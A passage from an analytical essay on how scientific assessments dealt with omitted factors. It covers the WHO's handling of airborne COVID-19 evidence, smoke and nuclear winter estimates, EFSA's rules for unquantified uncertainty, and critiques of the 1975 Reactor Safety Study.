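The best-known outbreak took place before the WHO's statement, on 10 March 2020, when 61 members of a choir in Skagit County, Washington, practised together for two and a half hours. One of them had cold-like symptoms. County health officials later counted 32 confirmed and 20 probable cases among the other 60, and two people died. Newspapers carried the story on 29 March. The officials thought that drops, touch and aerosols could all have contributed, since the singers sat close together and shared snacks. A later reconstruction by Shelly Miller and others, several of them signatories of the July appeal, argued that one person was unlikely to have sprayed or touched so many people across a room, and that inhalation was the most likely explanation. But the reconstruction covered a single event and relied on the singers' memories.

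A restaurant outbreak in Guangzhou shows how much the starting assumption mattered. In January 2020, ten people from three families fell ill after eating at neighbouring tables. The first investigators attributed this to droplets blown by the air conditioner. Yuguo Li and his colleagues re-examined the outbreak using a tracer gas and security video. They measured about one litre of fresh air per second for each person, roughly a tenth of what engineers usually recommend, and found that air was circulating around those three tables. The video showed no close contact that would explain the infections.

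Other cases involved people who never shared a room. In a New Zealand quarantine hotel, cameras showed guests opening their door 50 seconds after an infected neighbour closed his. Genetic sequencing linked their infections to his, and the corridor had no ventilation.

Studies of ventilation support the same conclusion. In late 2020, American researchers compared 169 primary schools in Georgia and found that infection rates were 39% lower in those that had improved their ventilation. Giorgio Buonanno and others studied more than 10,000 Italian classrooms, 316 of them with mechanical ventilation, and reported that pupils in the best-ventilated classrooms had at least a 74% lower risk of infection. Neither study assigned ventilation at random, and schools that improve ventilation may also be stricter about other precautions, so the exact percentages are not very reliable.

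Animal experiments avoid that problem. Mathilde Richard and her co-authors kept healthy ferrets in cages 10 centimetres from infected ones, behind grids that prevented contact, and three out of four caught the virus. Large drops could have crossed that gap, but the virus also spread when the same laboratory connected cages through more than a metre of piping. This shows that airborne spread is physically possible, at least between ferrets.

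Air sampling gave the most direct and most disputed evidence. John Lednicky's team collected air between 2 and 4.8 metres from patients in a Florida hospital room and grew live virus from it that matched a patient's strain, but they sampled only one room. In Singapore, Kristen Coleman and others had 22 patients breathe, talk and sing into a collector, and found that particles of 5 microns or less carried 85% of the viral genetic material. However, genetic material can come from dead virus, as the WHO had correctly pointed out in March.

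Each of these studies has a different gap, and it is very hard to explain all the results with falling drops. Airborne spread of COVID-19 is now as well established as it is for most diseases that doctors call airborne. It is less certain how much infection at close range comes from inhalation and how much from drops, and nobody has measured the split directly. Jimenez and colleagues consider inhalation predominant, and the physics supports this view, since in conversation only drops larger than about 300 microns can reach another person's face.

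### The defence of caution and the critics' answer

The WHO's advisers on infection control were mostly hospital clinicians trained in evidence-based medicine, according to *Miasmas, mental models and preventive public health*. This tradition gives more weight to randomised trials than to arguments from physics, because many treatments that ought to work turn out not to. The trials available in 2020 did not favour respirators. One trial of nearly 2,900 American health workers had found no significant difference in influenza between those wearing respirators and those wearing ordinary medical masks. A later trial by Mark Loeb and his colleagues, with about 1,000 health workers, found COVID-19 infections in 10.5% of the medical-mask group and 9.3% of the respirator group.

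This supports the WHO less than it seems to. The margin of error in Loeb's trial ran from a 23% lower risk with medical masks than with respirators to a 69% higher one, and participants could catch the virus at home or in the canteen, where they wore neither. More importantly, a trial of masks tests a policy for wearing them, and a respirator that staff wear for only part of the day may fail to protect them even when the virus is certainly in the air.

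Supply was a more pressing concern. In early March 2020 the WHO estimated that the world needed 89 million medical masks a month for COVID-19 and warned that the price of respirators had tripled. If every ward had demanded respirators, the staff who put patients on ventilators might have gone without. But according to the WHO's own brief, the American and European agencies recommended respirators for all care of COVID-19 patients and accepted medical masks where respirators ran short. A shortage is a reason to ration equipment and to say so, but it does not affect how a virus spreads.

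A false alarm could also have done harm. Hospitals might have closed wards that lacked special ventilation, and frightened people might have stayed away from treatment they needed. May Chu, an epidemiologist, told Nature that the WHO tends to be conservative to avoid putting out information that later proves incorrect. This is a sensible policy for an agency that 194 countries rely on, but it was at least as strong a reason not to publish the post of 28 March as it was not to announce early that the virus was airborne.

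The critics' best answer is that the WHO never held the evidence for droplets to the standard it applied to aerosols. In its March brief, the WHO discounted an experiment in which the virus survived for three hours in airborne particles, because the machine that made the particles did not resemble a cough. It also said that genetic material in air samples did not prove that live virus was present. Both objections were reasonable. For droplets, however, the WHO cited studies of family clusters, early cases and symptoms, together with the report on China. These sources show that people infect those close to them, which would happen whether the virus spread by droplets or aerosols.

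The WHO later commissioned a review of airborne spread that considered only whether researchers had found live virus in the air. According to Jimenez and colleagues, nobody had found the live pathogen in the air for tuberculosis, measles or chickenpox, and the WHO published no comparable review of the evidence for droplet spread. They also report that WHO advisers expected an airborne virus to be more contagious than the COVID-19 virus. However, tuberculosis spreads only through the air and is less contagious than COVID-19.

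The membership of the WHO's expert group probably contributed to this. Randall and colleagues write that it included several specialists in handwashing and none in airborne transmission. Without such a specialist, the group was unlikely to ask for proof that droplets fall.

### What the WHO could have written in March 2020

Using only what it knew at the time, the WHO could have said that COVID-19 spread mostly between people who were close together, that it did not yet know how much of this spread happened through the air, and that no existing study could have ruled out airborne spread in crowded or poorly ventilated rooms. It could also have advised people to open windows and avoid such rooms, and said that scarce respirators should go first to staff doing the most dangerous procedures.

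The WHO could have done this without siding with the aerosol scientists. It had a precedent in its own list of research priorities, which already included an unknown pathogen, "Disease X". Experiments would be needed to tell whether readers would have trusted the WHO less for admitting the gap. Japan's experts gave similar practical advice that same month. They had noticed that clusters formed in closed spaces, in crowds and during close conversation, and told people to avoid all three without waiting for agreement on how the virus spread.

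No one can say how many infections such a sentence would have prevented. Many governments had already closed restaurants and schools by then, for other reasons. Any benefit would most likely have come later in 2020, when governments reopened these places and spent heavily on plastic screens and disinfectant, which do little against aerosols.

### Later reviews

Soumya Swaminathan, the WHO's chief scientist, said as she was leaving the post in November 2022 that she regretted not having called the virus airborne much earlier. In April 2024, after long consultation with outside experts and four public health agencies, the WHO published a report on the terms used for pathogens that spread through the air. It dropped the 5-micron boundary between droplets and aerosols and used "infectious respiratory particles" for exhaled particles of any size. "Airborne transmission" now means inhaling these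 particles at any distance, and "direct deposition" means that they land on the eyes, nose or mouth. The report states that the new terms do not imply full airborne precautions for every disease that spreads this way, so it leaves open which precautions each disease requires.

In March 2026, Britain's official inquiry found that the country's first guidance for hospitals was "flawed" because it had not properly considered airborne spread (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, *Module 3 Report 'In Brief' summary*). Barry Jones, a doctor who campaigned for better protection of health workers, had told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) that government science advisers warned of aerosol spread as early as 14 April 2020 and were ignored. The inquiry's chair, Hallett (2026), recommended that in a future pandemic the guidance should cover all plausible routes of transmission until there is enough evidence to rule one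 out, and that the people who write it should explain their reasons. She also wanted them to include experts in viral transmission.

This recommendation reverses the burden of proof that Chapin established. It does not define "plausible", but that hardly matters for a new respiratory virus because there are only a few routes to consider. Paying for the precautions is harder, because hospitals that assume airborne spread from the first day need a stock of respirators and staff who can check that they fit. Hallett asked the four UK governments to review whether there were enough people qualified to do these checks.

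## Smoke in assessments of the effects of nuclear war

In October 1975 the US National Academy of Sciences released an assessment of how a large nuclear war would affect countries far from the fighting, and its president announced that humanity would survive. According to a later Academy account, assessments at that time did not consider how smoke from burning cities would affect sunlight. Two chemists raised the possibility in 1982, and scientists still disagree about how large the effect would be. Research flights settled the cause in the ozone case within three years of the discovery, but scientists cannot directly measure the smoke from a nuclear war that has not happened.

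### What the 1975 panel examined

The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency requested the study in April 1974. For the National Research Council's *Long-Term Worldwide Effects of Multiple Nuclear-Weapons Detonations* (1975), the panel assumed a war of about 10,000 megatons, with 5,000 explosions of one megaton and 500 of ten. It looked at three main ways in which the damage could reach distant countries:

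- **Fallout.** Radiation would increase genetic disease in the next generation by about 2%.
- **Ozone loss.** A nuclear fireball heats the air so much that nitrogen and oxygen combine into nitric oxide, which destroys ozone in the stratosphere. The panel expected the northern hemisphere to lose 30–70% of its ozone and the southern 20–40%, with most of it back in about four years.
- **Dust.** Explosions at ground level would throw soil into the stratosphere. The panel thought this would probably cool the climate no more than the eruption of Krakatoa did in 1883, but noted a large uncertainty.

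*Evolution of Knowledge About Long-Term Nuclear Effects*, a historical appendix to a 1985 report by the National Academies, states that assessments before 1982 left out the effects of smoke. Their treatment of fires was limited to local burning and heat. Spencer Weart's history *The Discovery of Global Warming* makes the milder claim that the 1975 group focused on dust without taking full account of smoke. On either account, readers got no judgement of how much smoke could cool the climate. Yet the agency's booklet on the study, *Worldwide Effects of Nuclear War*, described it as an inquiry into "all possible consequences".

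The Academy's president, Philip Handler, did add a warning in a covering letter. He wrote that much of the planet would appear to have recovered "if all relevant factors have indeed been adequately considered" (William Stockton, *Mankind would survive nuclear war*, Associated Press). That condition applies to every assessment, so it did not help readers find gaps in this one. The Federation of American Scientists, which campaigned for arms control, replied that "a single scientist, tomorrow or next year" might suggest a mechanism that would prove the Academy wrong.

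The Federation of American Scientists complained in its November 1975 newsletter, *How One Decision Maker Triggered the End of the World*, that Handler's letter announced a conclusion the study had not really reached. The letter was also the only readable part of a highly technical volume. The federation was a hostile critic, but other readers took a much less cheerful message from the study than Handler did. *The Effects of Nuclear War*, by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, summarised it as finding that a large war might do irreversible damage to the environment.

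The omission of smoke is harder to excuse than the ozone assessors' failure to think of an unknown reaction. Weart writes that people had known for decades that smoke from great forest fires could dim the sun thousands of miles downwind. Robert Ayres had included fires in a broad 1965 study of nuclear war and thought very severe effects possible, though he lacked the data to make a convincing case. Military habit may partly explain the omission. According to the National Academies, strategists planned around blast because every explosion was certain to produce it, and they treated fire as secondary. Although the 1975 panel could not have calculated the cooling, it could have written that cities and forests would burn, that smoke blocks sunlight, and that it had not estimated the amount of smoke.

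### How smoke could cause a famine

Paul Crutzen, an atmospheric chemist, had been collecting smoke samples in Brazil to find out how much carbon dioxide came from burning forests. In early 1982, he and John Birks circulated a draft paper for a study by the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences. The draft gave the first quantitative evidence that smoke from a nuclear war could block a large part of the sunlight. Around the same time, other scientists were studying how dust from an asteroid could have killed the dinosaurs, and a National Research Council panel was examining whether dust from nuclear explosions could have a similar effect. The panel immediately recognized that smoke might also be important.

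The mechanism has several steps:

1. The flash of the explosion sets fire to buildings and vegetation, and the blast starts more fires by wrecking what it hits. In Futurum's *Fire and ice*, the atmospheric scientist Brian Toon explains that a burning city can release about 100 times as much energy as the bomb itself.
2. Some of the carbon in the fuel does not burn completely and leaves the fire as soot.
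3. Hot air carries the soot upwards. If many fires merge into a firestorm, which draws air in from all sides, the column can rise much higher than the smoke from scattered fires. Water vapour condensing in the column releases more heat and lifts it further.
4. In the lower atmosphere, rain washes soot out within days or weeks. Soot near the top of this layer may escape, because sunlight warms the black particles, the particles warm the air around them, and the air rises into the stratosphere.
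5. It does not rain in the stratosphere, so the soot can stay there for years and spread around the world.
6. Less sunlight reaches the ground. Land cools within days or weeks and the oceans more slowly, rainfall decreases, and crops fail in countries that took no part in the war.

The cooling therefore depends on the amount of soot and on the height it reaches.

### Estimates since 1983

In *Nuclear winter*, Turco, Toon and colleagues (1983) made the first estimates of the effects on climate. They found that in many simulated wars of several thousand megatons, average light levels could drop to a few per cent of normal and land temperatures to between −15°C and −25°C. They called their results "necessarily imprecise". Their model was a single column of air over land, so it could not show how much warmth winds would bring from the oceans.

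The Academy's 1985 committee took 180 million tonnes of smoke as its baseline, but considered anything from 20 to 650 million tonnes plausible. It said it could not offer a "simple, unqualified finding" and called its report an interim statement. It also set out which partial conclusions the data supported and which research might reduce the remaining uncertainty. This was far more useful than Handler's 1975 letter.

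The Scientific Committee on Problems of the Environment (SCOPE), a body set up by the world's scientific academies and unions, organised an international study that appeared in the same period. Pittock, Ackerman and colleagues, in *Executive Summary of Volume I*, explain that such an assessment can analyse the worst case or the most probable one, and that they aimed for a middle ground. If a great deal of smoke rose several kilometres between spring and early autumn, they expected land under its densest patches to become 20–40°C colder than normal within a few days. A second volume, on farming, concluded that the indirect effects of a large war, above all on food, could be worse for the world than the explosions.

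Some estimates then came down. Richard Small and Brian Bush calculated that forests and grassland would produce 10 to 100 times less smoke than earlier studies had assumed. The SCOPE scientists thought this reduction went too far and raised Small and Bush's fuel figures by about a factor of ten. By then, cities had replaced forests as the main expected source of smoke, so the dispute mattered less. Climate models with oceans, winds and rain also gave milder results. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider argued that "nuclear autumn" would be a better name than "nuclear winter". By 1990 Turco and his co-authors themselves put the average midsummer cooling over land at northern middle latitudes at 10–20°C, with freezing temperatures in some places.

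Work resumed in 2007, when Alan Robock, Toon and others used modern climate models that included more of the upper atmosphere. In these models, sunlight lifted the soot higher than in earlier models, and the cold lasted for many years. With 150 million tonnes of soot, a figure they used for a war between the United States and Russia, the average global temperature fell by 7–8°C. For comparison, the last ice age was roughly 6°C colder than the pre-industrial climate. The earlier figures are for land in summer, so they are not directly comparable. More surprisingly, the world also cooled by about 1.25°C after a small war, in which they assumed that India and Pakistan exploded 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs and put 5 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere.

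In 2022 Lili Xia, Robock and others fed such results into models of crops and fisheries. They estimated that more than 2 billion people could die after a larger war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. These estimates depend on every earlier step being right and on assumptions about trade and stored food.

### The dispute over soot

Jon Reisner and his colleagues at Los Alamos, one of the US nuclear weapons laboratories, challenged the result for the small war in 2018. Robock's group had assumed how much soot would reach the upper atmosphere, whereas the Los Alamos group simulated the fireball, the fire and the rising smoke before modelling the climate. When they placed 5 million tonnes of soot at a height of 9 to 13 kilometres, their climate model showed about as much cooling as Robock's. Their simulated fires produced not much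 less soot, 3.7 million tonnes, but nearly all of it stayed below about 12 kilometres, where weather could remove it, and the effect on climate was small. The two groups therefore disagreed mostly about how high the soot would rise.

Robock, Toon and Charles Bardeen replied that Reisner's group at Los Alamos had modelled an American suburb, with much less to burn than a crowded Asian city centre, and had simulated only 40 minutes of a fire that would last for hours. The group then ran the model with far more fuel, about 730 kilograms per square metre. This time the model produced a firestorm, but only about 6% of the soot reached the stratosphere. The group also argued that its assumptions favoured its critics, since with realistic combustion chemistry its fires might give off only a tenth to a hundredth as much soot.

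A third group, at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, got results between those of the other two. *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (Benjamin Wagman and colleagues, 2020) modelled the same 100 bombs with different amounts of fuel. When 10 kilograms burned on each square metre, the soot mostly stayed low and had no significant effect on the global climate. When more than 100 kilograms burned and the fires emitted 5 million tonnes of soot, enough rose to cool the world by about 1.5°C, but it disappeared in about four years instead of the 8 to 15 years of earlier studies. The group described the assumption that all 100 bombs would cause fires like the one at Hiroshima as a worst case. Nagasaki did not have a firestorm of that kind. Their model of the smoke column also left out the removal of soot by rain as the smoke rose, which favours a large effect.

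Moisture may explain part of the disagreement. In 2022 Nathaniel Tarshish and David Romps found that a firestorm's plume needs the heat from condensing water to reach the stratosphere, so a model with dry air will keep the smoke too low. But a model that includes condensation without rain will probably let too much soot reach the stratosphere.

Both camps have relevant interests. Los Alamos designs nuclear weapons. Robock and Toon have campaigned against them, and Open Philanthropy has funded Toon's research. The Arms Control Association's *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* argues that such institutional incentives have long shaped how scientists judge these uncertainties. These interests are a reason to want more independent groups, but they do not show which simulation is wrong.

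Real fires have tested parts of the mechanism. Smoke from forest fires in British Columbia in 2017 rose from about 12 to 23 kilometres within two months as the sun heated it, so the lifting in step 4 does happen. Carl Sagan and others warned in 1991 that smoke from Kuwait's burning oil wells could harm harvests in Asia, but the smoke stayed low and the harm did not occur. Neither case closely resembles a burning city, because forest smoke contains much less black soot and oil wells burn as hundreds of separate small fires.

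The evidence is stronger for the later steps than for the earlier ones. If several million tonnes of soot reached the stratosphere, the world would very probably cool, since even the Los Alamos model produces cooling in that case. Whether 100 small bombs would put that much soot there is an open question. Surveys of fuel in target cities could provide part of the answer, because the Livermore results suggest that the outcome depends on whether a city has nearer to 10 or to 100 kilograms of fuel per square metre.

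### The 2025 report, link by link

Congress asked for a new assessment in its defence law for 2021. The committee behind the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) ran no models and did not predict the outcome of any war. Instead, it followed the chain of causes from the first explosion to the effects on society and listed what scientists do not know at each link:

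| Link | Main gaps the committee named |
|---|---|
| The war itself | The number, place and timing of explosions depend on human decisions |
| Ignition | Blast can put out flames, but can also leave smouldering rubble that starts larger fires |
| Fuel and fire spread | Few data on what modern cities contain, and fire models that work poorly there |
| Soot | The amount of soot per tonne of fuel, and its mixture of black and organic carbon |
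| Height and removal | The size and heat of urban fires, and how much soot rain would wash out |
| Climate | Clouds under extreme amounts of smoke, and an ocean response that rests on a single model |
| Ecosystems and crops | Many studies of gradual warming, few of sudden cooling |
| Society | Panic, hoarding, trade and the failure of connected systems |

The committee considered scientists' ability to simulate the climate relatively robust, but their understanding of fires, ecosystems and human behaviour much weaker. It suggested four war scenarios for future modelling, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads. Many earlier studies had assumed tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, an assumption that no longer matches the world's arsenals.

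Assessing each link separately is more useful than giving a single range because it shows readers what research to fund. If urban fuel is poorly mapped, for example, a new survey of cities would improve that estimate without requiring anyone to redo the rest. This format would also have prevented the mistake of 1975, when the panel overlooked smoke, because the panel would have had to write down every link between a burning city and a distant harvest.

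But the committee estimated the size of only a few of the gaps, and it declined to rank its recommendations. It warned that uncertainty accumulates along the chain. Suppose the amount of soot in the stratosphere is the product of four quantities, each typically wrong by a factor of two in either direction. If all four errors are in the same direction, the result is wrong by a factor of 16. If they are independent, some will cancel, and an error of a factor of four is more typical. An error range like this is far more useful to a minister than a list of thirty unknowns.

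The committee noted that dimming can level off once the smoke is thick enough, since soot cannot block light that other soot has already blocked. Errors in the estimated amount of soot may therefore matter less for the largest wars than for small ones, which are the kind Los Alamos and Robock's group disagree about.

The committee recommended that several groups run their models on the same cases, as climate modellers have done for decades. This would help supply the missing estimates of size. Fire modellers would give climate modellers a lower and an upper bound for the smoke. The climate modellers would run both and give their own bounds to crop modellers. Each group could then see how much of the spread in the results came from its own step.

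The committee left fallout out of the chain because it was not in the committee's mandate, and said so in the summary. Readers therefore know that the committee's account of the harm is incomplete because it omits fallout.

### The UN panel and its 2027 report

On 24 December 2024 the UN General Assembly created an independent Scientific Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War, which Ireland and New Zealand had proposed. UNA-UK, a British association that supports the UN, says 144 countries voted in favour. France, Russia and the United Kingdom voted against. According to Reaching Critical Will's *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war*, China voted in favour, and the United States, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea abstained. The last comparable UN study dates from 1988.

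The UN panel's mandate is wider than the American committee's. The UN disarmament office's page *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War* lists physical effects, including radiation, and social consequences at local, regional and planetary scales, from the first days to decades later. By contrast, governments kept military matters out of the mandate of the UN's scientific panel on AI. The UN appointed 21 members to the nuclear war panel, and they first met in New York in September 2025. They work in seven groups, meet every three months and will review existing papers, according to Jiji Press' *UN Nuclear war panel launched with Hibakusha as deputy chair*. They consulted governments and campaigners in April 2026 and scheduled a session in Geneva for September. Their report is due at the General Assembly in autumn 2027.

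The mandate requires the panel to identify areas for future research, which would cover missing data. It does not specify how members should report a pathway they cannot evaluate, or whether they should attach likelihoods or confidence levels, and the panel does not seem to have published its own rules. The panel could meet the research requirement by asking for better measurements of urban fuel, without telling governments that the forecast of a famine could depend on the results.

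The panel's membership should make the dispute over soot difficult to ignore. New India Abroad's *Indian-origin scientist joins UN panel to assess nuclear war impact* reports that one member, Manvendra Dubey, is an atmospheric scientist at Los Alamos. Another member, Masao Tomonaga, is a doctor who survived the bombing of Nagasaki. He told reporters that he hoped to show "through the power of science" that a nuclear war would annihilate the human race. None of the estimates above goes that far, and if the panel set out to prove it, it would repeat Handler's error in the opposite direction. The panel could instead publish the fuel load above which smoke from 100 small bombs would cool the world, and state how many of the likely target cities have measured fuel loads.

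## Rules that make assessors list what they left out

The UN's nuclear war panel has to work out for itself how to report a pathway it cannot evaluate. Assessors in food safety and nuclear power have long had rules for this. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the EU on risks in food, tells its experts how to describe an uncertainty they cannot quantify. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) assumes that any calculation of reactor risk is incomplete, and requires protection that does not depend on the calculation. The WHO included an unknown disease in its list of research priorities.

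### How EFSA treats what it cannot quantify

Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues (2018), in *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments*, set out the procedure that EFSA's experts must follow. For an assessment that needs its own plan, it works roughly like this:

1. The assessors define the question so precisely that, at least in principle, a study could settle it.
2. They list everything they can think of that makes the answer uncertain, including doubts about their own methods.
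3. They judge the combined effect of as many of these uncertainties as possible and express it as a probability or a range of probabilities.
4. They describe each remaining uncertainty in words. They explain which part of the assessment it affects, what causes it, why they could not quantify it, what they assumed about it and what might reduce it.
5. They put a short description of these unquantified uncertainties in the summary, next to the probability.

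The probability then holds only if the assumptions in step 4 are true. Assessors who state no assumptions usually assume, without saying so, that whatever they left out has no effect. Suppose a panel is 95% sure that an additive is safe if it does not build up in the liver, but cannot say whether it does. A reader who thinks there is an 80% chance that it does not build up can conclude only that the overall probability of safety is between 76% and 96%, depending on how likely a build-up is to cause harm.

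The most unusual rule forbids assessors to call an unquantified uncertainty negligible, minor, large or unlikely. If they feel able to use such a word, they must know something about the size of the effect, so they have to include the uncertainty in the probability, at least approximately. Under EFSA's rule, the ozone assessors of 1985, who called the effects of aerosols "minor" while admitting that they knew little about the reaction rates, would have had to give a probability or drop the word.

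EFSA does not ask assessors to mention unknown unknowns, because these affect every assessment. This spares readers a general warning like the one that the president of the US National Academy of Sciences attached to the 1975 nuclear war study. A second exemption, for assessments that follow a standard procedure, such as many of those for new products, is more questionable. If the assessors find nothing unusual about the case, they only have to name the procedure and report that they checked for anything unusual. This saves a lot of work, but readers can't tell whether the assessors checked carefully or copied the statement from the previous report.

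### Gelatine from the bones of cattle

An opinion on bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or "mad cow disease") shows how this procedure works. Cattle catch BSE by eating material from infected animals, and people who eat such material can develop a fatal brain disease. EU law therefore restricts gelatine made from the bones of cattle, sheep and goats. The World Organisation for Animal Health had proposed to treat all cattle gelatine as safe, and the European Commission wanted to know whether the EU could relax its own rules.

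In *BSE risk posed by ruminant collagen and gelatine derived from bones*, Koutsoumanis, Allende and colleagues (2024) first agreed with the Commission on the question they would answer. They would assume that manufacturers could use every bone, including skulls and spines with brain and spinal cord still attached. When assessing the risk to people, they would estimate how much infectious material someone might swallow, but not how many people would fall ill.

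The panel then described how gelatine could reach animals and people, but quantified only exposure through eating. Animals would get it in feed. People eat it and also encounter it in cosmetics, medicines and medical devices, some of which bypass the gut.

Its model measured infectivity in doses, with one dose being the amount that would infect half the cattle that ate it. Gelatine from all the bones of one infected cow contained a median of 0.26 doses, and gelatine from one infected sheep contained 4. When the panel simulated feeding a contaminated batch to cattle, gelatine from the infected cow caused fewer than one new case in up to 87% of the runs, compared with at most 7.9% for gelatine from the infected sheep.

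The panel also considered evidence from outside the model, which made the sheep result less alarming. Manufacturers do not currently make gelatine from the bones of sheep or goats, there is no evidence that classical BSE is circulating in those animals, and several of the model's assumptions were worst cases. The panel put the probability that eating the gelatine would cause no new case in cattle, sheep or goats at 99–100%. It based this on current knowledge and manufacturing practice, and wrote that the conclusion should be reviewed if either changed.

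The opinion does most of what Benford and colleagues ask. The abstract mentions the routes that the panel did not quantify, and the summary recommends assessing them. A hurried official would therefore see the gap, but might still misread the number, which is about animals, not people.

The wording on human risk is looser than the rule on vocabulary allows. Koutsoumanis and colleagues call the natural barrier that protects people from cattle BSE "substantial", although nobody has quantified it. If they knew that a person would need a much larger dose than a cow, they could perhaps have given a rough lower limit, but the Commission had agreed to exclude human illness from the question. The loose wording is still helpful in one respect. The panel adds that the barrier is weaker when the material bypasses the gut, so readers learn that people have less protection on the routes it did not assess.

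### What followed from the gaps EFSA listed

Titanium dioxide, a white colouring for sweets and sauces labelled E171 in the EU, is the clearest case of a gap affecting a decision. In 2016 EFSA found no concern about damage to DNA but noted a lack of good data on reproduction. Because EFSA had named this gap, the Commission asked companies for the data, and they paid for a large study in rats. It found no effect on reproduction or development, even at the highest dose.

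EFSA had treated the question of whether E171 damages DNA as settled until its new guidance on nanoparticles led a panel to re-examine the studies. *Safety assessment of titanium dioxide (E171) as a food additive* (Younes, Aquilina and colleagues, 2021) reported that titanium dioxide particles could break DNA strands and damage chromosomes. The panel could not say whether there was a dose below which this stopped, or which particle sizes were responsible, and nobody had done a suitable cancer study of the nanoparticles. Because the panel could not rule out harm, it no longer considered E171 safe. The EU withdrew its authorisation in early 2022.

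This does not show that E171 harms anyone who eats it. *Nano-ghosts*, a critical paper from around that time, calls the risk assessment biased towards "fictional 'nano'" in its subtitle. American regulators allow titanium dioxide at up to 1% of a food's weight, and in 2023 an expert committee of the WHO and the UN's food agency saw no need to set a limit on intake. The EU ban probably resulted more from the law than from the uncertainty guidance. EU law requires an additive to be shown to be safe, so an additive can lose its approval when assessors cannot tell whether it is.

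Where no law makes anyone responsible for filling a listed gap, it can remain for a decade. In 2012, EFSA reviewed a group of brominated flame retardants. These chemicals make consumer products harder to ignite, and some of them end up in food. In 2014, the European Commission recommended that governments monitor six of them. *Update of the risk assessment on emerging and novel brominated flame retardants in food* (Knutsen, Åkesson and colleagues, 2026) found that governments had since submitted food measurements for only two of the six, with 21 results for each, all too low to quantify.

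The 2026 panel had to assess 27 flame retardants but could judge the risk for only three. It found no health concern from those three in food, though for two of them this covered only effects other than cancer. It was at least 90% certain of almost every conclusion it reported. A reader who remembers "no health concern" and "90%" could overlook the other 24. Two of those cause cancer in rats and mice, but the panel could not judge their risk because it had no information on how much of them people eat. Knutsen and colleagues name every substance and explain what is missing, but giving a percentage only for the answered questions makes the whole assessment seem more certain than it is.

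Other panels have satisfied the guidance in ways that help readers less. *Welfare of pigs during transport* limits its uncertainty analysis to a table of sources of uncertainty, in no order of importance, so readers can't tell which of them could overturn the conclusions. *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla* omits the uncertainty analysis wherever the evidence was inconclusive, on the grounds that "inconclusive" already implies high uncertainty. This is logical, but it means that the questions the experts could not answer get the least analysis.

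In *Retrospective cumulative dietary risk assessment of craniofacial alterations by residues of pesticides*, EFSA's experts took the opposite approach and asked what the probability would be if they could quantify every uncertainty and include it in the calculation. A regulator who needs a yes or no may prefer this, but the answer includes judgements about things nobody has measured, and the regulator cannot separate those judgements from the rest.

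There is little evidence on whether officials use the information. According to *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, every EFSA panel and unit tried the draft guidance for a year, but the trial tested whether assessors could follow it. EFSA's *Uncertainty in scientific assessments* reports that officials at a 2021 workshop stressed how useful accessible information on uncertainty was. They were guests at EFSA's own training event, so their comments are weak evidence.

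EFSA does not seem to be planning any change. *Work-programme Scientific Committee cross-cutting guidance revision/development 2025-2027* (Maurici, 2025) lists no revision of the uncertainty guidance. According to EFSA's *Scientific Committee 131st Plenary meeting* (2026), a preliminary review in July 2026 confirmed that the guidance was still valid, and the full review was due by autumn.

### The Reactor Safety Study and its critics

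EFSA's rules depend on assessors noticing what they have left out. Nuclear engineers ran into the limits of this in 1975, when the NRC published its *Reactor Safety Study*, the first attempt to calculate the risk from American nuclear power plants as a whole. A team under Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worked as follows:

1. They chose an event that could start an accident, such as a broken cooling pipe, and estimated how often it happens.
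2. They drew an event tree, which branches each time a safety system could either work or fail.
3. For each system they drew a fault tree, which traces a failure back to pumps, valves, power supplies and human mistakes. The failure rates of these parts gave the chance that the whole system would fail.
4. They multiplied the probabilities along each branch and added up all the branches that ended in a melted core.

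If a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and the emergency cooling then fails one time in 500, that sequence melts the core once in 500,000 years. The team estimated the chance of a core melt from all sequences together at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year.

If analysts leave out an accident sequence, the total can be too low even if every number in it is correct. This problem, called completeness uncertainty, also affected the ozone models. Wider error bars do not represent it properly because they extend in both directions, whereas leaving out a way to melt the core can only lower the estimate. Pessimistic assumptions elsewhere may offset the omission, but only by luck.

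The team deliberately left sabotage out of the study. Engineers can count how often valves stick, but they have no comparable record for saboteurs, and saboteurs would choose a combination of failures that almost never happens by chance. Other omissions are more disputed. WISE, an anti-nuclear campaign group, writes that the study assumed reactors had no construction flaws, that parts did not degrade with age and that reactor vessels could not fail. The last claim is overstated, because the team included vessel failure but gave it a very low probability. The team also considered fires and earthquakes but gave them little weight. Later studies of individual plants have often found that these contribute about as much to the risk as equipment failures do.

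Omissions matter most when someone compares the total risk estimate with other risks. The study's executive summary compared reactor accidents with air crashes, dam failures and meteorites. Air crash statistics cover every cause, including bombs, but the reactor figure covered only the causes the team had modelled.

In 1977 the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues' *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* was published a year later. According to an NRC press release, the group found the error bounds "greatly understated", thought the executive summary had lent itself to misuse, and criticised the study team for evading some cogent comments from critics. In an interview for The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis said his group had no reason to think the risk estimate was too high or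 too low, and was sure only that the team had claimed to know the risk too precisely.

The industry disputed part of this. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which compared the Lewis findings with those of the power companies' research institute, argued that the study had most likely overstated the average risk by a factor of 12. But it also found the error bars too small by a factor of 13, which supports Lewis. In a later report, the institute conceded only that the bounds were "perhaps understated", according to the 1981 article *WASH-1400* (the study's report number).

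The review led the NRC to partly reject the study within months, in January 1979. Two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and the study's reputation recovered because it had identified the kind of weakness that led to the accident. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* treats this as a vindication. The accident supports the study's trees of possible failures more than its overall estimate, because one accident can show that a particular chain of failures was worth worrying about but cannot confirm a figure of one in 20,000.

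### Margins and layers for what nobody modelled

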